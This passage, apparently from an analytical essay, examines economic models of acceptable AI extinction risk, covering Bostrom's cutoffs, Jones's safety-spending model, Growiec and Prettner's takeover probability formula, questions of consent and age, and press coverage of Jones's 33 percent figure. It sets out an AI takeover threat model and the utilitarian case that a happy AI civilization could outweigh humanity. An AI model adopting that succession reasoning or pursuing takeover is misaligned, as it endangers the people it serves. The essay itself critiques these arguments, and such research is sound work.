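With S at 1,000,000, the cutoff is 0.14 percent if the AI civilization is worthless, and only 0.27 percent if it is worth half as much as the human one. If it is worth 99 percent as much, the cutoff rises to 12 percent. If the two are worth the same, the cutoff returns to 97 percent, and if the AI civilization is worth even slightly more, no risk of human extinction is too high.

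In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warns that people at AI companies might reason this way. He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the sum of well-being across all beings that can feel. AI minds might be far more numerous than people and get more pleasure from the same energy, so a total utilitarian could favor giving them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that discusses a compromise giving such minds 99.99 percent of resources and humans the rest.

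Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. Under that definition, human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe if the future were full of happy AI minds.

Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies would endorse human extinction. He worries about choices where keeping humans safe would limit future well-being. For example, if voters decided to keep humans in control permanently, a utilitarian might decide that releasing an AI that could take over was worth the risk of extinction. As evidence that such views exist, he cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't show how many of them would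 act on that belief.

Hendrycks links these views to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Members of the movement responded in an online discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI minds might feel nothing or might suffer. Another argued that an AI with the wrong goals would pursue those goals rather than anyone's well-being.

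These replies are good reasons to expect f to be well below 1, and even at 0.9 the cutoff is only 1.3 percent. But expected value depends on the average over all possibilities, and a 1 percent chance that an AI civilization would be 100 times as valuable as a human one is enough to bring that average up to 1. A total utilitarian therefore can't justify caution just by doubting that AI minds would be happy.

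Hendrycks proposes an alternative called Eigenism, in which people give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected to. One participant in the discussion objected that, by the theory's own figures, a family dog has about 75 percent of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The theory would give distant descendants and AI minds less weight than living people, but they could still outweigh the living if there were enough of them. For the populations in *Astronomical Waste* to leave Bostrom's cutoff at 50 percent, each future person would have to count about 1/10¹⁹ as much as someone alive today.

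## Models with much lower cutoffs, and the price of reducing the risk

Giving full weight to a long future can produce a cutoff below 1 percent, but Growiec and Prettner get one while discounting the future at 3 percent a year. In their main scenario, a one-time risk of extinction is acceptable only if it is below 0.28 percent, about a hundredth of Jones's cutoff of 29 percent.

They also ask how much people should pay to remove the risk, which a cutoff doesn't show. Jones has studied this question too, using the same dollar values for life that he used to calculate his cutoffs.

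### How an AI takeover enters the model

Growiec and Prettner study transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They ask whether it arrives (with probability p₁), whether it then takes over the most important decisions (p₂), and whether its goals conflict with human well-being from the start (p₃). If its goals are good at first, it might still fail to correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The probability of catastrophe is

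p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four probabilities is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent.

An AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile. It might leave out something people need, such as fresh water, or produce something that kills them. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up for decades, or the AI might stop working after people have come to depend on it.

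In this model, very fast growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover with 1.75 percent without one. They accept that AI under human control could also raise growth, but they leave this out of the calculation. If it raised growth to 5 percent a year, the cutoff for a takeover would fall from 0.28 percent to about 0.17 percent.

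### Why the cutoff is so low

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who adds up people's discounted utility. The utility function has the usual curvature parameter, γ, set at 1.5 in the main scenario. Utility is zero when consumption is at the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If people today consume $47,000 a year, the minimum is one dollar a year.

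With γ at 1.5, the ceiling on utility is 2, and people today fall short of it by only 0.0092. The shortfall shrinks at half the rate of economic growth, so

U(no AI) = 2/0.03 − 0.0092/(0.03 + 0.00875) = 66.429,

U(AI) = 2/0.03 − 0.0092/(0.03 + 0.15) = 66.615,

and the cutoff is 1 − 66.429/66.615, or 0.28 percent. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, which is a slip.) People are already so close to the ceiling that even infinite consumption would raise the cutoff only to 0.36 percent.

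The table shows how the cutoff changes with γ. The values of a life-year are not in the paper, but they follow from its utility function.

| Curvature of utility | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | 3 | Any risk short of certain extinction |
| γ = 1 | 11 | 45% |
| γ = 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% |
| γ = 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% |

Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, based on what people pay for safety. If it were worth 430 years of consumption, a year of life would be worth about $20 million, and the average American's remaining 40 years about $800 million. US agencies value a life at around $10 million.

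Growiec and Prettner chose a γ of 1.5 because studies of how people handle financial risk support a value in that range. But those studies measure only how quickly extra consumption loses value, not how much better an ordinary year is than being dead. In this model, that depends on where utility reaches zero. Setting that point at a minimum of one dollar a year makes an ordinary year look almost perfect.

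Longer lives are the other big difference from Jones's model. The next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's γ, growth rates and discount rate, and changes only the value of a life-year and the death rate. Cutting the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the discount rate from 3 to 2.5 percent, as it would in Jones's model.

| | Life-year worth 430 years of consumption | Life-year worth 6 years of consumption |
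|---|---|---|
| AI does not lengthen lives | 0.28% | 16% |
| AI halves the death rate | 17% | 30% |

These two changes are enough to move the cutoff from 0.28 percent to Jones's result. The discount rate matters much less. The cutoff stays between 0.08 and 0.28 percent across Growiec and Prettner's range of discount rates, from 0.2 to 5 percent. Curvature by itself also has a moderate effect. If the value of a life-year is held at six years of consumption and lifespans don't increase, raising γ from 1.5 to 2 lowers the cutoff from 16 percent to 8 percent.

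Growiec and Prettner do discuss longer lives. They agree that AI might reduce other dangers and that this would favor taking the risk, but they think the effect would be small. They expect humanity to survive for at least thousands of years without AI, so AI could remove little extinction risk. Jones makes a different point, about ordinary deaths from cancer and heart disease. In his model, about one person in a hundred dies each year, a far higher rate than any plausible risk of extinction from causes other than AI.

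Their planner ignores those deaths because it cares about the well-being of the average person alive at each date, so nothing is lost if one person dies and another is born. A 60-year-old hoping for a cure would see it differently. The 0.28 percent cutoff therefore suits people who care about humanity's survival and living standards but not about how long each person lives.

Humanity's survival may also be worth more than the usual price of a life implies. Growiec and Prettner note that people can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for extinction. Humanity might therefore reasonably fear extinction more than each person fears death. This supports a lower cutoff than Jones's, but it gives no particular reason to value a life-year about 70 times as highly.

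### Extinction later, or a little risk every year

The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This reflects the same tolerance as the 0.28 percent cutoff, because at a discount rate of 3 percent, everything that happens after 196 years has 0.28 percent of the total weight. At a rate of 1 percent, extinction would have to come at least 613 years after the takeover.

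If the risk of immediate extinction were 0.003 percent, the planner would accept a further risk of up to 1.2 percent that everyone would die 50 years later. A continuing risk is harder to accept. If the yearly risk rose as the economy grew and then leveled off, the planner would accept it only if it leveled off at about 0.009 percent or less. If it kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would in practice never use the AI.

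### Would people give up seven eighths of their consumption?

Growiec and Prettner next suppose that nobody can stop AI development, and calculate how much people would pay to make it safe. They set γ at 1 here, which they consider conservative. To avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. To avoid a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and another 1 percent risk 50 years later, they would give up 25 percent.

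The 87.5 percent is less extreme than it sounds, because it assumes growth of 30 percent a year. Someone who starts at $47,000 would have to live on about $5,900 at first, but would be back at $47,000 within seven years and far richer soon after. The sacrifice amounts to a seven-year delay in getting rich. With ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year, people would still give up 68 percent under the same formula, even though they would then need about 65 years to get back to $47,000.

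The 68 percent figure is hard to believe, and it depends on the one-dollar minimum. Under this utility function, a year on $5,900 is about 81 percent as good as a year on $47,000, so deep poverty seems a small sacrifice. Valuing a life-year at six years of consumption lowers the figure to 48 percent. Many people would still refuse to give up half their consumption for life to avoid a one-in-ten risk of death, though perhaps fewer would refuse if their children faced the risk too.

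The main scenario's γ of 1.5 does much worse on this test. To avoid the 10 percent risk, people would agree to start on less than $3 a year, which is too little to survive on, and would need more than 30 years to get back to today's living standard. Growiec and Prettner say only that people would pay "almost all of consumption" when γ is above 1, and warn that applying such functions to extinction is largely uncharted. The same function produces the 0.28 percent cutoff, so that cutoff is no more credible than the prediction that people would accept less than $3 a year.

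Even a believable estimate of willingness to pay would only set an upper limit on what is worth spending to remove the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and conclude that spending is far too low. Whether more spending would help depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which their calculation leaves out.

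### Jones on how much to spend

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones begins with Covid-19. The risk of death during the pandemic was about 0.3 percent, and Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as they cut back on economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, which suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The comparison shows that a rich society can bear such a cost, but not that the cost was worth it. Nobody chose 4 percent as the right amount to pay, and 1.3 million Americans died anyway. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was optimal. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he found that society would pay as much as 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44 percent.

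A more direct argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5 and 6 percent of GDP a year. The calculation counts only people now alive, but it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

Jones's model drops that assumption. People face a one-time risk of extinction ten years from now and can spend part of their income until then to reduce it. In the baseline, the risk starts at 1 percent, and spending can at most halve it. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, which is half of the possible reduction.

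The best plan spends money until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety. Jones writes this as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the remaining risk. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption (about 180 today). The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

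| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
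| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend on reducing the risk can rise or fall as spending becomes more effective, because ineffective spending isn't worthwhile and very effective spending achieves its purpose with less money. In the baseline, the best amount would drop to zero if either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending were a fifth as large.

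Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also drew 10 million random combinations of them, with starting risks between zero and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the combinations and zero in 33 percent. With starting risks of up to 10 percent, the average was 20.7 percent of GDP.

### Ten years of spending for one

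The figures in Jones's March 2025 draft appear to be too high, because the model counts ten years of spending as if it were one year's. He estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would total 158 percent of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk.

Valuing a life at $10 million leads to the same conclusion. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, a reduction worth $25,000 per person, so no safety agency that used this value would approve the program.

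Counting all ten years of cost reduces the best level of spending in the baseline to zero, and most of the random combinations with risks of up to 2 percent would also give zero. The published results understate the cost by a factor of ten, so they are correct for risks ten times as large. The best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a starting risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent for a starting risk of 5 percent. Spending becomes worthwhile at a starting risk of about 2.4 percent.

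Jones's main conclusion therefore holds for anyone who accepts the 5 or 10 percent risk that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey. At a risk of 1 percent, it holds only if spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes. If spending a tenth of a year's GDP reduced the risk as much as he expects a full year's GDP to, the best spending at a 1 percent risk would be about 2 percent of GDP a year.

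The first projects might well be that effective, because current spending is so small that researchers may not yet have tried some cheap and useful ideas. But nobody has measured this, and Jones's July 2025 slides list both the current level of spending and the evidence that it works as open questions.

### Airbags and AI safety

The economist Justin Wolfers brought Jones's argument to a wider audience in a September 2026 article, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* His later summary of the article, *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers, 2026), compares AI safety to airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion. Wolfers thinks the same reasoning could justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year on AI safety, or more than $300 billion.

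Ten years of such spending would cost about $3 trillion. To be worth that much, it would have to prevent 300,000 expected deaths, which for a population of about 340 million means lowering the risk by 0.09 percentage points. To save lives as cheaply as airbags, at $1.2 million each, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.7 points. At a starting risk of 1 percent, Jones's assumptions imply a reduction of only 0.03 points, which meets neither threshold. At 10 percent, they imply 0.3 points, which easily meets the first but not the second.

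Safety agencies know roughly how many lives airbags save because they can compare crashes with and without them. AI safety has no such record. Safety rules might also slow AI down, whereas airbags don't slow cars. In a follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) accepts that investors might lose trillions of dollars because he thinks the stakes are in the quadrillions or more. This is a good answer about investors' money, but it leaves out the people who would die waiting for cures, whose lives should be weighed against the lives that safety work would save.

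### Is concern for the distant future necessary?

Neither Jones's main results nor the airbag comparison gives any weight to people not yet born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing catastrophes, including nuclear wars and pandemics, without relying on longtermism, which gives great importance to the far future. They object that a prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on that.

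Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths in the United States. At the official value of $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion. A $100 billion program that achieved this would return 34 times its cost, even counting only Americans alive today.

Cost-benefit analysis also sets a limit on safety spending. Once a further measure costs more than $10 million per expected death avoided, the government should spend the money on something else. A longtermist would continue far beyond that point, but the extra spending might not make people much safer. In Jones's table, valuing one future generation nearly doubles optimal spending but lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67 to 0.56 percent, because half of the original risk can't be removed however much is spent.

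In practice, governments may do less to reduce the risk than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Andrew Leigh gives two reasons in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). Future generations would benefit from safety but can't pay for it now, and every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it contributes. A country that counts only its own citizens will therefore reject some measures that are well worth their cost to the world.

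### An acceptable risk can still be too high

Suppose AI would halve the death rate but launching it carries a 5 percent risk of extinction. That risk is far below Jones's 29 percent cutoff, so launching is better than never launching. Suppose also that a safety program costing $1,000 per person would lower the risk to 4 percent. At $10 million per life, that one-point reduction is worth $100,000 per person. Launching without the program would be a serious mistake, even though the original risk was below the cutoff.

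The best level of risk depends on what it costs to reduce the risk further, and it is usually above zero. If reducing the risk from 4 percent to 3.9 percent cost $20,000 per person, the reduction would be worth only half its price. The cutoff doesn't affect whether a reduction is worth its price. It matters once people have made all the worthwhile reductions, because the remaining risk may still be too high to accept.

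The assumptions that produce a high cutoff also make safety more valuable, though a high cutoff is sometimes taken as a reason to worry less about it. Each percentage point of risk reduces life expectancy by 0.6 years in the 40-or-60 example, where the cutoff is 33 percent, and by 14 years in Bostrom's model, where the cutoff is 97 percent. People who expect AI to give them 1,400 years of life should therefore be willing to give up much more to make it safe than people who expect only 20 extra years.

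Jones's own model gives high cutoffs when AI lengthens lives, but in his August 2025 slides he calls it "straightforward" to justify spending $100 billion a year on reducing the risk. He told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would justify action on a large economic scale.

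## Who gains, who bears the risk and who decides

A cutoff calculated for the whole population is based on an average person. A launch would expose everyone to the same risk of death, but old people have fewer years to lose than young people. The sick and the poor may also have more to gain than the healthy and the rich, if the benefits reach them.

### Age and health

Bostrom's formula can be applied to one person by replacing the average of 40 years with that person's own remaining years. The table shows the results for a technology that adds 20 years to every life and for one that gives everyone 1,400 years. These figures are not in his paper. The discounted ones use constant death rates, as his model does.

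| Years left without the technology | 20 years added | 20 years added, 3% discount rate | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 99.6% | 87% |
| 20 | 50% | 31% | 98.6% | 62% |
| 40 | 33% | 15% | 97% | 44% |
| 70 | 22% | 7% | 95% | 31% |

People with different numbers of years left disagree most about how much risk to accept when the gain is modest. If the technology adds 20 years of life and people discount future years at 3 percent, someone with five years left would accept about ten times as much risk as someone with 70. If success means 1,400 years of life and people don't discount, they hardly disagree, because even 70 years is tiny by comparison.

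Maximizing average life expectancy can mean approving a launch that makes half the population worse off. Suppose half of the people have five years left and the other half have 70, and a launch has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone immediately but would otherwise add 20 years to every life. Average life expectancy rises from 37.5 years to about 40. Each person in the older half gains 12.5 expected years, while each person in the younger half loses seven.

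The acceptable risk of catastrophe would also depend on age if cures lowered everyone's death rate by the same percentage. If death rates rise by 9 percent with each year of age and cures halve them, the highest acceptable risk, counting only years of life, is about 12 percent for a 20-year-old, 16 percent for a 40-year-old and a third for an 80-year-old.

Poor health raises the cutoff at any age. Suppose a technology would extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 60 and restore full health. The cutoff is 40 percent if their health now scores 0.9 on the QALY scale, and 73 percent if it scores 0.4.

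People would also disagree about when to launch. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, and a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years. Bostrom's timing rule implies that someone expected to live five more years should want to launch immediately, while someone expected to live 70 more years should want to wait 14 years, until the risk is 11 percent. Only about 6 percent of the people in the first group would live to see that launch. Real children should want to wait even longer, because their present death rates are far below the one in 70 a year assumed here.

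### Income and access

Income matters in Jones's model because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. For a single gamble on growth of 10 percent a year, with γ at 2, the cutoff is 10 percent for someone who consumes half the American average, 4.9 percent for someone at the average, and 2.4 percent for someone at twice the average. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs are 33, 29 and 27 percent. Income makes little difference in that case because most of the benefit is extra life, which all three people value highly.

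These figures assume that everyone's income grows equally fast. If owners of AI companies took all the extra growth, the poorer person's cutoff for growth alone would fall from 10 percent to zero. If that person still benefited from the lower death rate, the cutoff would be 27 percent.

Access to treatment matters even more. Suppose superintelligence gave half of humanity 1,400 years and left the other half with their ordinary 40. The cutoff calculated from the average lifespan would still be 94 percent, but the untreated half would face the risk of death and get nothing in return. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might gain exceptional profits and glory, but he leaves these differences out of his analysis.

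### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, because people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and those close to death can't wait for the risk to fall. If each year of life counts double for the older half in the example above, the cutoff for the population rises from 35 percent to 43 percent.

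Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations, which might otherwise lead them to prefer a later launch. A baby born in one of the richest countries can expect to live more than 25 years longer than one born in one of the poorest. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller.

The argument depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are those who have lived fewer years so far, the younger half gets the double weight, and the cutoff falls to 29 percent. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose.

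Bostrom finds it more plausible to judge who is worst off by total lifespan, past and future. By this measure, people now about 80 may be the worst off in rich countries, because children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and people over 100 have already lived longer than most children will. Since most people are younger than 80, this too favors an earlier launch, though he is unsure about poor countries, where many infants die.

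But Bostrom assigns priority by how people would fare without a launch, and the worst-off people would be those a failed launch killed young. A child who died at ten would have had a far shorter life than an 80-year-old who died on the same day. A prioritarian could therefore give extra weight to the lives that turn out shortest. If the older half in the example are 80, the younger half are 10, and the value of a life rises with the square root of its total length, the cutoff falls from the original 35 percent to 26. Concern for the worse off can support either an earlier launch or a later one.

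Someone who wants to help the worst off also has safer options. Many people in poor countries die of diseases that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, and paying for vaccines and clinics puts nobody else at risk. The case for an early launch is stronger for old and sick people whom no existing medicine can save, though even they may prefer to wait. Bostrom notes that old people often care about grandchildren who would be better off waiting, so giving more weight to old people's concerns slightly favors delay.

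### Killing 97 percent to give the rest long lives

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader described a technology certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years of life each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the technology would pass Bostrom's simple test. That test treats a given chance of killing everyone the same as the certain death of that percentage of people.

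Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out how gains and losses are distributed, and pointed to his later, more complex models. The reader answered that those models have the same problem at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best plan under these models is to launch when it reaches 32 percent. By the same calculation, a launch that was certain to kill 32 percent of people would also be acceptable.

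The reader is right about this. The later models give less value to the later years of each life, but they don't compare what happens to one person with what happens to another. With a 3 percent discount rate and Bostrom's medium curvature, the cutoff drops from 97 percent to 35 percent, and so does the share of people whom a launch could acceptably kill. Bostrom discusses distribution at length, but his formulas don't include it.

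The reader also adjusted the deal to remove other objections. A lottery could choose the victims individually, so that everyone faced the same risk, or in whole groups of relatives and friends, so that fewer survivors would lose someone they loved. Most people would still find the deal horrible.

A technology can be acceptable even if it is certain to kill some people. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. But the risk to each person is small, and voters can change the rules of the road. Neither is true of launching a technology that kills a third of humanity, even if the other two thirds benefit. The same goes for a launch with a one-third risk of killing everyone.

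### Nobody has asked the patient

A patient normally agrees to risky surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives (Fortune, 2026).

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's wishes. In the model, a planner who adds up years of life decides whether and when to operate. Kulveit pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand, none of which is included in a count of quality-adjusted years.

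Bostrom answered that AI might help people understand the world, by explaining it better or by improving their minds, and that most people already rely on devices they don't understand. That may be true, but it doesn't address Kulveit's larger point. People could want to understand their world without wanting an AI to alter their minds, and the model includes no way of finding out what they want.

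The acceptable risk also depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose three people have 5, 40 and 70 years left, a technology would add 20 years to each life, and the discount rate is 3 percent. A planner who adds up their discounted years would accept a risk of up to 25 percent. If each person votes for whatever gives them the most discounted years, a majority would accept up to 15 percent, and all three would accept up to 7 percent. The two older people could therefore outvote the youngest, who has the most to lose and in reality might be a small child with no vote.

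People tolerate much more risk when they choose it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks of voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, with risks that people can't easily avoid, such as those from electric power. Starr found that, for a similar benefit, people accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as imposed ones. If that ratio held for AI, someone who would choose a 30 percent risk for themselves would accept only a 0.03 percent risk imposed by others. Starr studied small risks to individuals, so the ratio may be very different for extinction. But even a ratio of ten would reduce Jones's 29 percent cutoff to about 3 percent.

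Much of the evidence behind Jones's value of a life-year comes from workers who took dangerous jobs by choice. People may demand far more compensation for an imposed risk than these workers did for theirs. Raising the value of a life-year wouldn't capture this difference, because that value nearly cancels out of the calculation when the benefit is also extra life. The model would need a separate penalty for imposing risk on people who refuse it.

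Supporters of an early launch can reply that anyone who objects to imposing deaths without consent must also count the deaths from delay. An 80-year-old who would gladly take the gamble can't if everyone else decides to wait. About 62 million people die each year, and a successful launch might have saved most of them. A launch with a 10 percent risk would mean 820 million expected deaths, about as many as in 13 years of delay.

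People who want a risky medical treatment can usually take it without endangering anyone else, but nobody can launch superintelligence only for those who agree. Most people who wait will get another chance to decide, whereas extinction is irreversible. Both points support a limit on imposed risk well below the cutoff, but they don't justify an indefinite delay, because everyone now alive would then die without the cures.

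A commenter on Haggstrom's blog gave a more practical reply to his call for majority consent, arguing that leaders have made most decisions in history without a vote. The commenter would welcome a vote on AI but thinks one is very unlikely. That prediction is fair, but it doesn't show that developers are entitled to go ahead without asking. Most of those past decisions also left people alive to object and to replace the leaders.

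### What the public would accept

*New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It puts aviation's risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI are at least 4,000 times as high. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares the estimated risk from AI to five Dreamliner crashes every day.

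Taken literally, the aviation standard is far stricter than almost any cutoff. An expected 150 deaths a year is equivalent to a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 55 million. If the expected deaths from AI were 4,000 times higher, at 600,000 a year, the equivalent extinction risk would be about 0.007 percent a year. Even that is about a fortieth of the one-time risk that is acceptable in Growiec and Prettner's model in return for faster growth.

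But the level of safety people expect of AI may differ from the most risk they would tolerate. Airlines have shown that flying can be very safe, so people have good reason to demand the same elsewhere, but they might accept more risk from a technology that could cure cancer. The result is good evidence that Australians want strict safety standards, but weak evidence about how much safety they would give up for longer lives.

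In *The Argument*'s survey of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27 percent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title of the accompanying discussion, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), refers to the quarter of voters who thought extinction likely but didn't list AI among their top issues.

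The evidence doesn't show that voters "don't care", because they could name only two issues. Someone worried about rent and medical bills may still strongly oppose risking everyone's life. They may also doubt that their vote would make any difference, and even if they expect a disaster, that doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

A better survey would describe both the danger and the reward. Kruger does this on a web page, asking visitors to imagine a global vote on whether to build superintelligence. Building it would have a 90 percent chance of bringing a utopia, with every disease cured, lives as long as people want and great wealth for all, and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Developers would go ahead only if a majority voted yes. Anyone who followed Jones's 29 percent cutoff or Bostrom's 97 percent cutoff would vote yes.

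Even this question leaves out the option to wait. Someone who voted no might accept the same offer at a 1 percent risk, and someone who voted yes might prefer to spend ten years making the system safer. The wording would matter too. Patients choosing a cancer treatment answered differently when they saw life expectancies instead of chances of survival. A useful survey would vary the risk, the number of extra years and the length of the wait, and compare the answers of old and young people.

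The commenter on Haggstrom's blog would accept a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for lives of 1,000 years. Haggstrom expects most people to refuse that offer, but the commenter wasn't sure a referendum would reject it. Both were guessing about what the public would choose and wanted someone to find out.

### Jones, Anthropic and the 33 percent

In June 2026, news that Jones was joining Anthropic drew attention to his three-year-old working paper. *Anthropic Economist Called Risk of Human Extinction "Optimal"*, an article on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, traced the interest to a Financial Times story about his research on superintelligent AI. On June 25, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic*, quoted a sentence from the paper on social media. Jones had written that, with logarithmic utility, it is "optimal" to accept a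 one-in-three risk of human extinction in return for a two-thirds chance of a 55-fold rise in living standards.

Six days later, the Ukrainian news site Focus published *"Acceptable" 33 Percent Probability of Human Extinction* (Kovalenko, 2026), based on a report by Futurism. The article printed Jones's sentence accurately, including the condition about logarithmic utility, but then said that Jones himself considers a 33 percent chance of humanity's death acceptable because AI could bring an economic boom.

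The paper doesn't support that statement. The 33 percent applies only with logarithmic utility and an invented extinction risk of 1 percent a year. With γ at 2 or 3, or a yearly risk of 2 percent, the paper's best plan carries a total risk of 4 percent or less. In the article published by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones called the one-in-three result "surprising" and warned that his results were not recommendations.

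The calculation does contain something troubling, however. "Optimal" is a stronger word than "acceptable", since it implies that people with those preferences would be wrong to refuse. The reward in the calculation is also only money, with no cures or longer lives. Kulveit had warned that people would quote Bostrom's results without the caveats, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible, so economists who publish such a memorable number should expect the same.

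Kovalenko also quoted social media users who objected that extinction isn't like poker. A poker player can trust the odds because good bets pay off over many hands, but humanity has only one life to bet. This is a reasonable objection to maximizing average wealth, but Jones maximizes expected utility, which gives large losses more weight than equal gains and is meant to apply to single gambles too. People can still reject that standard for extinction, but they need a better reason than the gamble happening only once.

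Anthropic's job offer can't explain the result, because Jones published the paper in 2023. Kovalenko suggests that Jones's view suits the company, which she accuses of using public worry about AI to appear morally superior to its competitors. The article offers no evidence that Anthropic hired him because of the 33 percent figure, and Jones has also argued for spending far more on AI safety.

Jones's model shows why people might not want an AI company to decide for them. Jones has said that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be less averse to risk than the public. Suppose a company's leaders have logarithmic utility and everyone else has a γ of 2. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the leaders would want to run the AI for 40 years, while everyone else would want to stop after four and a half years. If the AI ran for the full 40 years, everyone else would be 22 percent worse off in expected utility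 than if nobody had ever turned it on.
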